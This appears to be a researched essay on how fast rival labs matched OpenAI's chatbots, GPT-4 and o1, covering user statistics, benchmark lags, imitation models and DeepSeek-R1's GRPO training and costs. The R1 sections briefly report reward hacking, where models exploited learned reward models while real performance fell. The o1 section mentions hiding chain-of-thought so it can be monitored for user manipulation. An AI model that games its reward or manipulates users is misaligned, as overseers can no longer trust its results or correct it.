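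OpenAI's competitors were more hesitant. Glaese and colleagues wrote that Sparrow's rules needed "substantial expansion and refinement before real-world usage". Thoppilan and colleagues found that LaMDA was still below human level in safety and in backing its claims with sources. Google had also just had an embarrassing public argument over LaMDA, after one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, claimed it was sentient. The papers don't record how the companies decided what to release, but ChatGPT had similar shortcomings, so those decisions depended at least partly on how much risk each company would accept.

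Anthropic came closest to saying it had held back on purpose. A commenter in a LessWrong forum discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* quoted the company as saying it had begun to deploy its assistant, Claude, once publicly available systems were no longer so far behind it. This implies that Anthropic had earlier withheld a system further ahead of anything the public could use. The discussion also includes a second-hand report that an Anthropic employee said the company wanted to be near the front in capabilities, but not at the very front, to avoid speeding up a race.

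Such explanations are convenient for a company that came second, because they present a late product as a choice. The April 2022 paper makes Anthropic's explanation more believable, because it shows that the company had a working assistant more than seven months before ChatGPT. It doesn't show whether Anthropic could have served millions of people then, or whether they would have liked its assistant as much as ChatGPT.

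### Claude, Ernie Bot and Bard

Three notable competitors to ChatGPT opened to outside users within a week of each other in March 2023. Anthropic released Claude on 14 March, 104 days after ChatGPT. The Chinese search company Baidu opened Ernie Bot to invited users on 16 March and to the Chinese public at the end of August. Google had announced Bard, which ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, on 6 February, and let in the first users from a waiting list in the United States and Britain on 21 March.

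Bard and Ernie Bot were poorly received. An advertisement for Bard contained a false statement about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Baidu showed recorded demonstrations of Ernie Bot instead of a live one, and its shares fell during the presentation. Claude attracted less public attention because Anthropic first offered it mainly to businesses. None of this measures how the chatbots compared with ChatGPT, and investors were partly reacting to fears that Google and Baidu would lose their search business.

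Rivals took about three and a half months to offer the public a product similar to ChatGPT. That interval is a poor measure of how long the technique takes to copy, because Anthropic and Google had their systems before ChatGPT came out. They needed the time mostly to decide to release products and to turn their research models into them. They still hadn't matched the frontier, since OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, on the same day that Anthropic released Claude.

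### The largest audience

ChatGPT had a million users five days after its launch, and UBS estimated that about 100 million people used it in January 2023. *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists the weekly user figures that OpenAI has announced since then: 100 million in November 2023, 300 million in December 2024, 800 million in October 2025 and more than a billion at the end of August 2026. Adam Fry, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, gave a figure of 1.2 billion on 2 November 2026, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). At the start of December, OpenAI still put the number at just over 1.2 billion, including more than 100 million paying customers.

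Google's Gemini, the successor to Bard, reached a billion monthly users in August 2026, up from 400 million in May 2025 (International Business Times' *Google's Gemini App Surpasses 1 Billion Monthly Users, Becoming Fastest-Growing Product Ever* (2026) has the intermediate figures). Meta claimed more than a billion monthly users for its assistant in autumn 2025. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* notes that these numbers are not directly comparable with ChatGPT's, because OpenAI counts weekly users. Comparing them directly understates ChatGPT's lead, since a service's monthly audience must be at least as large as its weekly one.

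The research firm Sensor Tower estimates monthly figures for all the assistants in 25 countries. The table gives its figures from Business Standard's *ChatGPT market share slips below 50% as Gemini, Claude gain ground*.

| Assistant | Monthly users, December 2025 | Monthly users, May 2026 | Market share, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.05 billion | 1.11 billion | 46.4% |
| Gemini | 533 million | 662 million | 27.7% |
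| Claude | 60 million | 245 million | 10.3% |

These estimates are rough. Google claimed 900 million monthly users for Gemini in the same month, over a third more than Sensor Tower found. Sensor Tower gives Meta's assistant only 2.5 per cent of the market, which is hard to reconcile with a billion users unless most of them reach it through Meta's other apps. But ChatGPT ranks first in every count. Sensor Tower also found that ChatGPT's share had fallen steadily, from 65.3 per cent in December 2024.

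### What a market lead says about technique

Judging by publication dates, OpenAI was about a month ahead of its closest rival in RLHF, which can't explain why it has led in audience for four years. Anyone who measured technical leads by numbers of users would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had kept its method secret, when it had published the method before ChatGPT existed.

Other advantages better explain ChatGPT's audience. It was free and easy to try, and for several months it had no well-known competitor. People who had learned to use it had little reason to switch to an assistant that was about as good. Distribution also matters, since Google can put Gemini in front of everyone who uses its search engine or an Android phone. Changes in market share are also a poor guide to technique. Claude's share more than tripled in five months, but that doesn't show that its models improved nearly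 that much relative to ChatGPT's.

A large audience can still help a company improve its models. Ouyang and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks and compared them with InstructGPT, which was trained on customers' requests. Raters preferred InstructGPT to one version 78 per cent of the time and to the other 79 per cent. The public collections consisted largely of tasks whose answers are easy to mark, such as classification, while more than half of what customers wanted was open-ended writing and brainstorming. A company with a popular product knows what people ask for, and subscriptions help pay for more compute.

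This advantage has limits, because Anthropic had obtained good results with paid crowdworkers and no public product. The larger audience also did not keep OpenAI ahead in revenue. Anthropic had passed it by July 2026, mostly because of business customers, according to a report by The Information summarised in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026). Two months earlier, Sensor Tower had counted more than four ChatGPT users for every Claude user.

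## GPT-4 and the open copies, 2023–2024

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and no other company had a better model for almost a year. That spring, many engineers came to believe that such leads could not last, because small teams were turning a model from Meta into imitations of ChatGPT for a few hundred dollars each. An open-weight model comparable to GPT-4 took 16 months to appear, and it came from one of the largest companies in the world.

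### A year at the top

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 with its predecessor, GPT-3.5, and with the best language models from other developers. The table gives the scores on five of the seven benchmarks used.

| Benchmark | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Best rival language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 86.4 | 70.0 | 70.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 92.0 | 57.1 | 58.8 |
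| HumanEval (short programs) | 67.0 | 48.1 | 26.2 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 80.9 | 64.1 | 70.8 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 87.5 | 81.6 | 85.1 |

GPT-3.5 had trailed the best rival on four of these five tests, so OpenAI did not start with a general lead. GPT-4 then beat the best rival by nearly 16 points on MMLU and 33 on school mathematics, although its training data included some of the mathematics benchmark's practice problems. Some systems designed for a single test came closer, and one beat GPT-4 on DROP.

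The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. Seventeen models held first place between then and June 2026. Of these, OpenAI's o1 stayed there longest, at 98 days, and the median stay was about seven weeks.

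The index covers only models released since 2023, so it leaves out GPT-3, which may have led for longer. It also ranks models by their best estimates, even when the margins of error overlap. For example, GPT-4's first version scores 125.8 (interval 121.4 to 133.4), and Anthropic's Claude 2, from July 2023, scores 119.4 (interval 115.7 to 125.4). Counting leads by model also understates how long a company led in some later cases, since o1 took first place from another OpenAI model.

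GPT-4 stayed on top for so long partly because OpenAI did not replace it with anything much better. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI designed the next versions, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, to be cheaper and faster rather than smarter. Anthropic therefore had to catch up with a model that was barely improving. OpenAI did not use its year in front to get further ahead, as the leader would in a local takeoff.

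### What OpenAI withheld

OpenAI had published GPT-3's architecture and training settings. For GPT-4, it disclosed only that the model was a transformer trained to predict the next token on public and licensed data, then fine-tuned with RLHF. It withheld the model's size, the hardware, the training compute, the training method and how it assembled the data, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4".

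Either reason could justify withholding the details, so it isn't clear from the report how much each one mattered. Safety is a weak reason to hide a parameter count, which is useful mainly to someone who can afford to train a model that big. In 2023 few companies could, and they were OpenAI's competitors. OpenAI did say that it planned to share more details with outside parties, who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

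Other researchers had to guess GPT-4's size and the amount of training data. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) used OpenAI's graph of losses and Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law to estimate about 17 trillion parameters and 28 trillion training tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training would have taken 2.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate is 2.1 × 10²⁵, less than a hundredth as much. A competitor that believed the higher figure might well have concluded that it could not replicate GPT-4.

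In 2018, Google released BERT's code and weights along with the paper. By 2024, the leading companies disclosed so little that Epoch AI's table has no training-compute figures for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 2.1 or OpenAI's o1. The table does have figures for many open-weight models, including Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

### Compute, timing and secrecy

Training compute best explains why GPT-4's lead lasted as long as it did. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists Google's PaLM at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, GPT-4 used about 67 times as much compute as GPT-3 and eight times as much as PaLM. Claude 2 used about a fifth as much as GPT-4, though Epoch AI labels that figure speculative. Rivals had been about level with GPT-3.5, so the simplest explanation is that OpenAI was the first to buy the next very large amount of compute.

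OpenAI reduced the risk of this purchase by training much smaller models first. It fitted their losses to the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is the training compute, a and b are constants, and c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove. Models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute were enough to predict its final loss accurately. From models with at most a thousandth of the compute, OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve most groups of programming problems. These forecasts depended on training methods that behave the same way at every scale, and OpenAI did not explain how it had developed them.

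A model as good as GPT-4 soon needed much less compute. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, scores 133.0 on the ECI and used less than a sixth of GPT-4's compute. At the rate of improvement Ho and colleagues had estimated, the expected saving would be at least that large. But a developer in 2023 did not yet have most of these improvements, so it would have needed nearly as much compute as OpenAI used.

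Rivals also started late. Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 finished training in early August 2022, 218 days before its release. OpenAI then spent six months making its answers safer, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023). A company that changed its plans in response to ChatGPT therefore started almost four months after GPT-4 had finished training. OpenAI had the trained GPT-4 for 570 days before the public could use Claude 3 Opus, though Anthropic must have had Opus for part of that time.

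A late start explains Google's position less well. Google published PaLM in April 2022, so it was training very large language models before OpenAI had finished GPT-4, but it had not yet spent as much on a single model as OpenAI spent on GPT-4. For Google, at least, starting late and having too little compute are much the same explanation, because the company could have paid for a bigger model earlier.

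The case that secrecy slowed replication is weaker. Meta matched GPT-4 with a dense transformer, the ordinary kind that uses all its weights on every input, so a follower did not need an unusual architecture. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI and knew how it trained large models. Rethink Priorities estimated that knowing GPT-3's training settings would have saved a follower little compute. The saving may have been larger for GPT-4, because OpenAI had developed more of its methods in private. Secrecy also kept outsiders from learning enough about GPT-4 to copy it deliberately, as Meta had done with GPT-3.

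### The "no moat" memo

A few weeks after GPT-4's release, a Google engineer, identified by Fortune (2023) as Luke Sernau, argued in an internal memo that neither Google nor OpenAI could stay ahead. Patel and Ahmad published the memo on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (2023). In business, a moat is an advantage that protects a company from competitors. Patel and Ahmad wrote that they disagreed with the memo, but it attracted a lot of attention. The software developer Simon Willison called it the most interesting thing he had read about language models in a while (*Leaked Google document*, 2023).

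Sernau's argument rested on what had happened to LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters that Meta announced on 24 February 2023. Meta had not made the weights public, but they leaked within about a week. In mid-March a group at Stanford released Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions. Later that month researchers from several universities released Vicuna, trained on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Training Vicuna cost about $300, and its developers claimed that it reached 90 per cent of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's Bard, as judged by GPT-4.

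Fine-tuning had become this cheap partly because of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a large table of weights unchanged and trains two thin tables whose product is added to it. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has about 16.8 million numbers. Two thin tables, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096, have 65,536 in total, or 1/256 as many. With LoRA, one person could fine-tune a small LLaMA model in hours on a single graphics card, and others could download the changes and combine them with their own.

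Sernau thought that many quick improvements of this kind would overtake the giant models, which companies could retrain only occasionally and at great expense. He wrote that the best small models were "already largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT". He also doubted that Google could keep secrets, because its researchers regularly left and took what they knew to other companies.

This is close to Hanson's picture of progress, but the low prices are misleading. The $300 for Vicuna does not include the cost of training LLaMA, which Meta had already paid. Volunteers had inherited the most expensive part of the work through a leak, and the memo gave little reason to expect that companies would keep supplying new base models for others to improve. (A base model is one that has learned to predict text but has had no further training.)

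### What the imitations had learned

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested whether cheap imitation could reproduce ChatGPT's abilities. Seven of the paper's eight authors, all at Berkeley, had built Koala, one of the imitations that Sernau cited as evidence. The team fine-tuned the base models GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Most of this data was ChatGPT's answers to a wide range of requests, including about 50,000 conversations from the website ShareGPT.

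About 70 crowdworkers then compared the imitations' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70 per cent of the best imitation's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. Gudibande and colleagues wrote that this quality surprised them at first. They saw the same trends when they used GPT-4 as the judge.

The results were very different on tests with definite right answers. Broad imitation did not improve the base models' scores on MMLU, HumanEval or Natural Questions (a set of factual questions), and sometimes lowered them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31%.

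| Base model | Before imitation | After broad imitation | After imitation on similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |

For the last column, the researchers asked ChatGPT to write 6,000 factual questions and answers in the style of the benchmark. Training on these closed nearly two-thirds of the gap between the larger model and ChatGPT. Imitation could therefore transfer a narrow skill, but only if the follower collected data for that skill. To match ChatGPT on all skills, a follower would have needed a far larger and more varied dataset than anyone had.

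The crowdworkers had mostly been responding to style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also used one 13 per cent of the time. After training on the full collection, it used one 81 per cent of the time, almost as often as ChatGPT did when it answered a second time. The imitations had also picked up ChatGPT's confident tone. In one example, an imitation's explanation of a machine-learning method had the same layout as ChatGPT's but was completely wrong. The human test also left out programming questions, one of the imitations' weak areas, because crowdworkers could not judge them reliably.

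Gudibande and colleagues attributed this to the amount of data. A model gets most of its knowledge from its initial training, which used roughly a thousand times as much data as the imitation training. Fine-tuning mainly changes how a model presents the knowledge it already has. Training it to copy the answers of a more knowledgeable model may even teach it to guess, since it learns to give confident answers to questions it lacks the knowledge to answer. Moving to a larger base model improved the scores far more than adding imitation data did.

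The study was limited to simple fine-tuning of models with at most 13 billion parameters, although the researchers noted that a follower could also use the stronger model's feedback for reinforcement learning. They trained on ordinary chat answers, not on the long written reasoning that later models produce. They also wrote that a company can easily copy a competitor's style and behaviour if their base models are equally good. The study's results make a cheap route to GPT-4's level in 2023 implausible, but they don't show that other well-funded laboratories were far behind.

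### How long open models took

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, on 23 July 2024. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) rated its quality as comparable to GPT-4's on many tasks. Sernau had been right that anyone would be able to download a model this good. But Meta had built it by training a very large base model, the approach Sernau had thought would lose, rather than through small improvements by volunteers.

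Sixteen months had passed since GPT-4's release, but other reasonable comparisons from the same period give very different lags.

| Closed model | Open-weight model credited with matching it | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, November 2022 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | SemiAnalysis composite | 19.7 months |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | Meta's own assessment | 16 months |
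| GPT-4, June 2023 version | Llama 3 70B, April 2024 | ECI | 10 months |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | SemiAnalysis composite | 7 months |

According to the first row, open models did not match GPT-3.5 until July 2024, which is odd because GPT-3.5 was much weaker than GPT-4. Cloutier and colleagues averaged scores on four benchmarks of mathematics, programming and knowledge, each scaled so that the best result was 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, scored 39.9. The next large Meta model they selected, Llama 3.1 405B, scored 86. They chose only a few notable models from each period, so an open model they left out may have passed 75.7 earlier. The lag of 19.7 months also starts with the launch of ChatGPT, when the public first saw GPT-3.5.

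On the ECI, Llama 3 70B scores 122.5, slightly above the June 2023 version of GPT-4 (121.7) but below the March version (125.8). By these scores, whether open models had caught up by April 2024 depends on which version of GPT-4 is used for comparison. But the differences are smaller than the margins of error, so the index can't show whether they had.

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the usual lag at about a year, near the middle of this range. This average is a better guide to the period than any single pair of models, but it combines quite different cases. Open models took over a year to match GPT-4, which was a large jump, and only seven months to match GPT-4o, which was a small one. By the time open models caught up, neither model was still at the frontier. Anthropic had released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scores 130.0 on the ECI, a month before Llama 3.1, and OpenAI had released o1 before DeepSeek-V3.

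## o1 and DeepSeek-R1, 2024–2025

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. It was the first prominent reasoning model, a language model trained to work through a long chain of steps before it answers. It solved hard mathematics and programming problems far more often than GPT-4o. OpenAI kept the training method secret, but 130 days later DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model with similar scores, and published its own method.

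### What o1 could do

By 2022 researchers had found that language models solve more problems when the prompt asks them to think step by step. A transformer does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so a longer answer gives it more computation, and it can use the intermediate results it has already written. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, described o1 as a specialised extension of step-by-step prompting. The difference was that OpenAI had trained the model to write useful steps. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that reinforcement learning had taught o1 to correct its mistakes, split difficult steps into simpler ones and try another approach when the first was failing.

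OpenAI's main example was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. Each paper has 15 problems with whole-number answers, so a program can mark it. The table compares o1 with GPT-4o and o1-preview, the early version that OpenAI released the day it announced o1. The full o1 followed on 5 December.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
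| AIME 2024 (% correct) | 9.3 | 44.6 | 74.4 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science (% correct) | 50.6 | 73.3 | 77.3 |
| Codeforces, programming contests (rating) | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |
| MMLU, general knowledge (% correct) | 88.0 | 92.3 | 90.8 |

The AIME, GPQA and MMLU scores are for one attempt per problem, while the Codeforces ratings allowed ten submissions. When OpenAI ran o1 64 times on each AIME problem and took the most common answer, the score rose to 83 per cent. Using a separate scoring program to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93 per cent.

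OpenAI also published two graphs of o1's accuracy on AIME. In one, accuracy rose steadily with the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and in the other it rose with the compute spent on thinking about each problem. Both graphs showed compute on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain of the same size required several times as much compute. Still, developers now had two new ways to improve results by spending more on compute, in addition to training a larger model on more text.

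o1 solved eight times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o, close to the tenfold improvement in Hanson's test. Measured by errors, the gain was smaller, since the share of wrong answers fell by a factor of 3.5. On MMLU, errors fell only from 12 per cent to about 9. OpenAI's human testers preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks. The jump was therefore very large in subjects with definite answers and modest elsewhere, which makes it a weak example of the sort of advance a local takeoff would need.

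Other laboratories were close to the idea. Google DeepMind and Berkeley had published a paper in August 2024 reporting that giving a small model more compute while it answers could let it beat one 14 times larger on some problems, according to *o1* (2024), a web page that collects material on OpenAI's model. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, a newsletter article, noted that Anthropic had already been having Claude write hidden reasoning before some answers. OpenAI's contribution was to combine known techniques and train on them at a large scale.

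### What OpenAI kept hidden

OpenAI said it had used "large-scale" reinforcement learning, but did not disclose the algorithm, the training problems, how it rewarded answers or how much compute it used. Users of o1 could not read the model's raw reasoning, only a summary written by a model.

OpenAI gave several reasons for hiding o1's reasoning. It wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs that a model was manipulating the user, and thought this would work only if it did not train the reasoning to look acceptable. It did not want to show users unfiltered reasoning. It also cited competitive advantage. Hiding the reasoning made o1 harder to copy by distillation, because a competitor could collect the answers but not the thousands of words of reasoning behind them.

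OpenAI had nevertheless helped its rivals considerably. It reported that reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning worked and that more of it gave better results, and it published the scores to aim for. It also published o1-preview's full reasoning on several sample problems. Laboratories that had been weighing several approaches, including this one, now knew which to pursue.

### R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models. R1-Zero was an experiment in training a model to reason by reinforcement learning alone, and R1 was the version intended for users. DeepSeek posted the paper in January 2025, and *Nature* published a revised, peer-reviewed version in September.

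R1-Zero and R1 both began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on problems whose answers a program could check. Its collection included 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. It left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to check automatically.

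The reward had two equally weighted parts. The accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer matched the reference answer or, in programming, whether the code passed a set of tests. The format reward depended on whether the model put its reasoning and answer in separately marked sections. DeepSeek did not reward particular ways of reasoning, and it gave R1-Zero no worked solutions to imitate.

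Rewarding a model by fixed rules is simpler than RLHF, because nobody has to train a reward model, and harder to exploit. When DeepSeek used a reward model for helpfulness in another experiment, the reward kept rising while the trained model's performance on programming problems fell. But fixed rules work only for tasks with checkable answers, which is a serious limitation for writing or advice.

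### The GRPO rule

To turn these rewards into changes in the weights, DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the program compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here r is the reward for one answer, and A is its advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. DeepSeek used groups of 16, but a group of four is enough to show the calculation. Suppose the question asks for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 20, which is 210. All four answers have the right format, so they get the same format reward, which cancels out when the mean is subtracted.

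| Answer | Accuracy reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| 200 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 190 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 400 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25. The average squared difference from it is (0.75² + 3 × 0.25²)/4 = 0.1875, so the standard deviation is √0.1875 ≈ 0.433. Dividing the third column by 0.433 gives the advantages.

If three of the four answers had been right, each right answer would have had an advantage of only 0.58, and the wrong one would have had −1.73. Rare successes and rare failures therefore have the largest effect. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every difference from the mean is zero and the model learns nothing from the accuracy reward. A model can learn by this method only from problems it sometimes solves, so the quality of the base model matters a great deal.

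The algorithm also limits how far one group of answers can move the model. For each answer it maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where ρ is the answer's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, for example, making the correct answer more likely stops counting as an improvement once its probability has risen by 20 per cent. GRPO also subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference model, as OpenAI had done with InstructGPT. DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the model could still change a great deal over the whole of training.

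PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF, needs a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict the expected reward. GRPO replaces this prediction with the group's mean reward, which saves memory and computation. But when Guo and colleagues compared the two on a smaller model, PPO did nearly as well after careful tuning. A rival could probably have managed without GRPO, though with more computation and tuning.

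### The rise on AIME

R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 per cent to 77.9 per cent during training. (The January version of the paper gave the final score as 71.0.) Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the score to 86.7. Training took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question.

The answers also grew much longer, although DeepSeek had not rewarded length. Words associated with checking, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", became five to seven times as frequent. In one example, the model broke off an algebra solution, wrote "Wait, wait", and went back over the problem from the beginning. The word "wait" was almost absent early in training and became common after step 8,000.

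Part of the late improvement came from allowing longer answers. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and answer length jumped. The model had apparently been reaching the old limit on some problems.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and the model was poor at writing and general questions. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained it in four stages.

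DeepSeek first fine-tuned the model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, which human annotators and DeepSeek-V3 had produced by rewriting correct R1-Zero solutions in a conversational style. The second stage was reinforcement learning like R1-Zero's, with an extra reward for keeping to one language. In the third, DeepSeek used the resulting model to generate many solutions, kept the correct ones, and fine-tuned V3-Base on about 600,000 of them together with 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks. The last stage was more reinforcement learning, which combined rewards for correct answers on checkable problems with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training with them allowed the model to exploit them.

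The table shows the effect of each stage. AlpacaEval measures how often an automated judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 1,444 | 24.7 |
| R1 after the first examples | 59.0 | 1,534 | 50.1 |
| After the first reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 1,687 | 55.8 |
| After the 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 1,746 | 62.1 |
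| Finished R1 | 79.8 | 2,029 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero scored within two points of the finished R1 on AIME and four points higher on GPQA Diamond. The many later stages mostly made the model more useful for programming and conversation. RLHF's central idea was also simple but needed a lot of practical work before it became a product.

DeepSeek released R1's code and weights on 20 January 2025 (The Star, *OpenAI expects another ‘seismic shock’ from China*, 2026). The licence let anyone use them commercially and train other models on R1's outputs, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*. DeepSeek also released six smaller models distilled from R1.

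### How close R1 came to o1

Guo and colleagues compared R1 with the version of o1 that OpenAI released to developers on 17 December 2024. They took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to access from mainland China, so the test conditions may have differed.

| Test | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (contest mathematics) | 96.4 | 97.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (recent programming problems) | 63.4 | 65.9 |
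| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Aider (editing code) | 61.7 | 53.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 47.0 | 30.1 |

R1 equalled o1 in mathematics and contest programming but not in factual knowledge. Sceptics had expected a similar or worse result. When DeepSeek released an early version, R1-Lite-Preview, in November 2024, the forum post *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights* rated it better than o1-preview at mathematics, equal at coding and worse at other tasks. The post also included a warning that Chinese companies tended to tune their models to benchmarks more than leading Western companies did, although DeepSeek did not seem to have done this much before.

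R1 did well on tests written after July 2024, when its base model's training data ended. It scored 78.8 per cent on that year's Chinese high-school olympiad, compared with 10.8 for GPT-4o, and the LiveCodeBench problems in the table date from August 2024 onwards. If R1 had merely memorised old test questions, it should have done much worse on new ones. These results are stronger evidence than DeepSeek's filtering, which removed training text that shared long runs of words with the test questions but, as DeepSeek acknowledged, could not catch paraphrases.

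The AIME of February 2025 provided another check, because it took place after R1's release. DeepSeek later reported that R1 scored 70 per cent on it, while OpenAI reported 79 per cent for o1. The gap is fewer than three of the 30 problems across the two papers, but R1's equal score on the 2024 papers may have slightly overstated how close it was to o1.

R1 also did well outside examinations. Four days after its release, it shared first place with o1 and a Google model in a Chatbot Arena ranking that adjusts for length and formatting. People on that site compare anonymous answers to their own questions. Huan Sun of Ohio State University, who tested R1 on scientific tasks such as analysing and visualising data, told Nature that it was not the most accurate model but had one of the best balances of ability and cost (reprinted in Scientific American as *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in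 Landmark Paper*). R1 was weaker in some areas than its headline scores suggested, as sceptics said, but those scores reflected a real and fairly general ability to solve problems.

### What R1 cost

The revised paper gave R1's training cost for the first time. DeepSeek used 512 Nvidia H800 processors and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour for each.

| Work | Processor-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
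| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating data for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

R1-Zero's training run took about 198 hours and R1's about 80, less than 12 days in total. That total leaves out salaries, earlier experiments (including trials with a smaller model on other chips), and the base model, which cost roughly another $6 million according to Scientific American. Much of the surprise over R1's price came from comparing a single training run with the full costs of American laboratories.

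DeepSeek's figures also suggest that outsiders had overestimated how much computation R1's reinforcement learning required. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* includes an earlier estimate of about 6 × 10²³ FLOP and $1 million, which assumed that R1 had to generate about 2 trillion tokens. But R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, or about 5.3 million answers. Even if every answer had reached the maximum length, that would be only about 210 billion tokens. R1's own training added less than half as many processor-hours as R1-Zero's had taken, so the total was probably well under a trillion tokens.

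This hardly changes the estimate for the whole model, because most of the compute went into V3-Base. Its 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, at six operations per parameter per token, give about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI puts all of R1's training at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and o1's at a speculative 4 × 10²⁵. For o1, Epoch assumes that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o and that the later training added relatively little compute. If both estimates are right, R1 reached similar scores with a tenth of the compute, though some of the reduction would come from improvements in the base model rather than in the reasoning training.

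### The other followers

DeepSeek was one of several laboratories that released reasoning models within six months of OpenAI's announcement.

| Date | Model | Developer | Days after 12 September | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 69 | No |
| 28 November 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 77 | Yes |
| 19 December 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 98 | No |
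| 20 January 2025 | R1 | DeepSeek | 130 | Yes |
| 20 January 2025 | Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI, China | 130 | No |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 165 | No |

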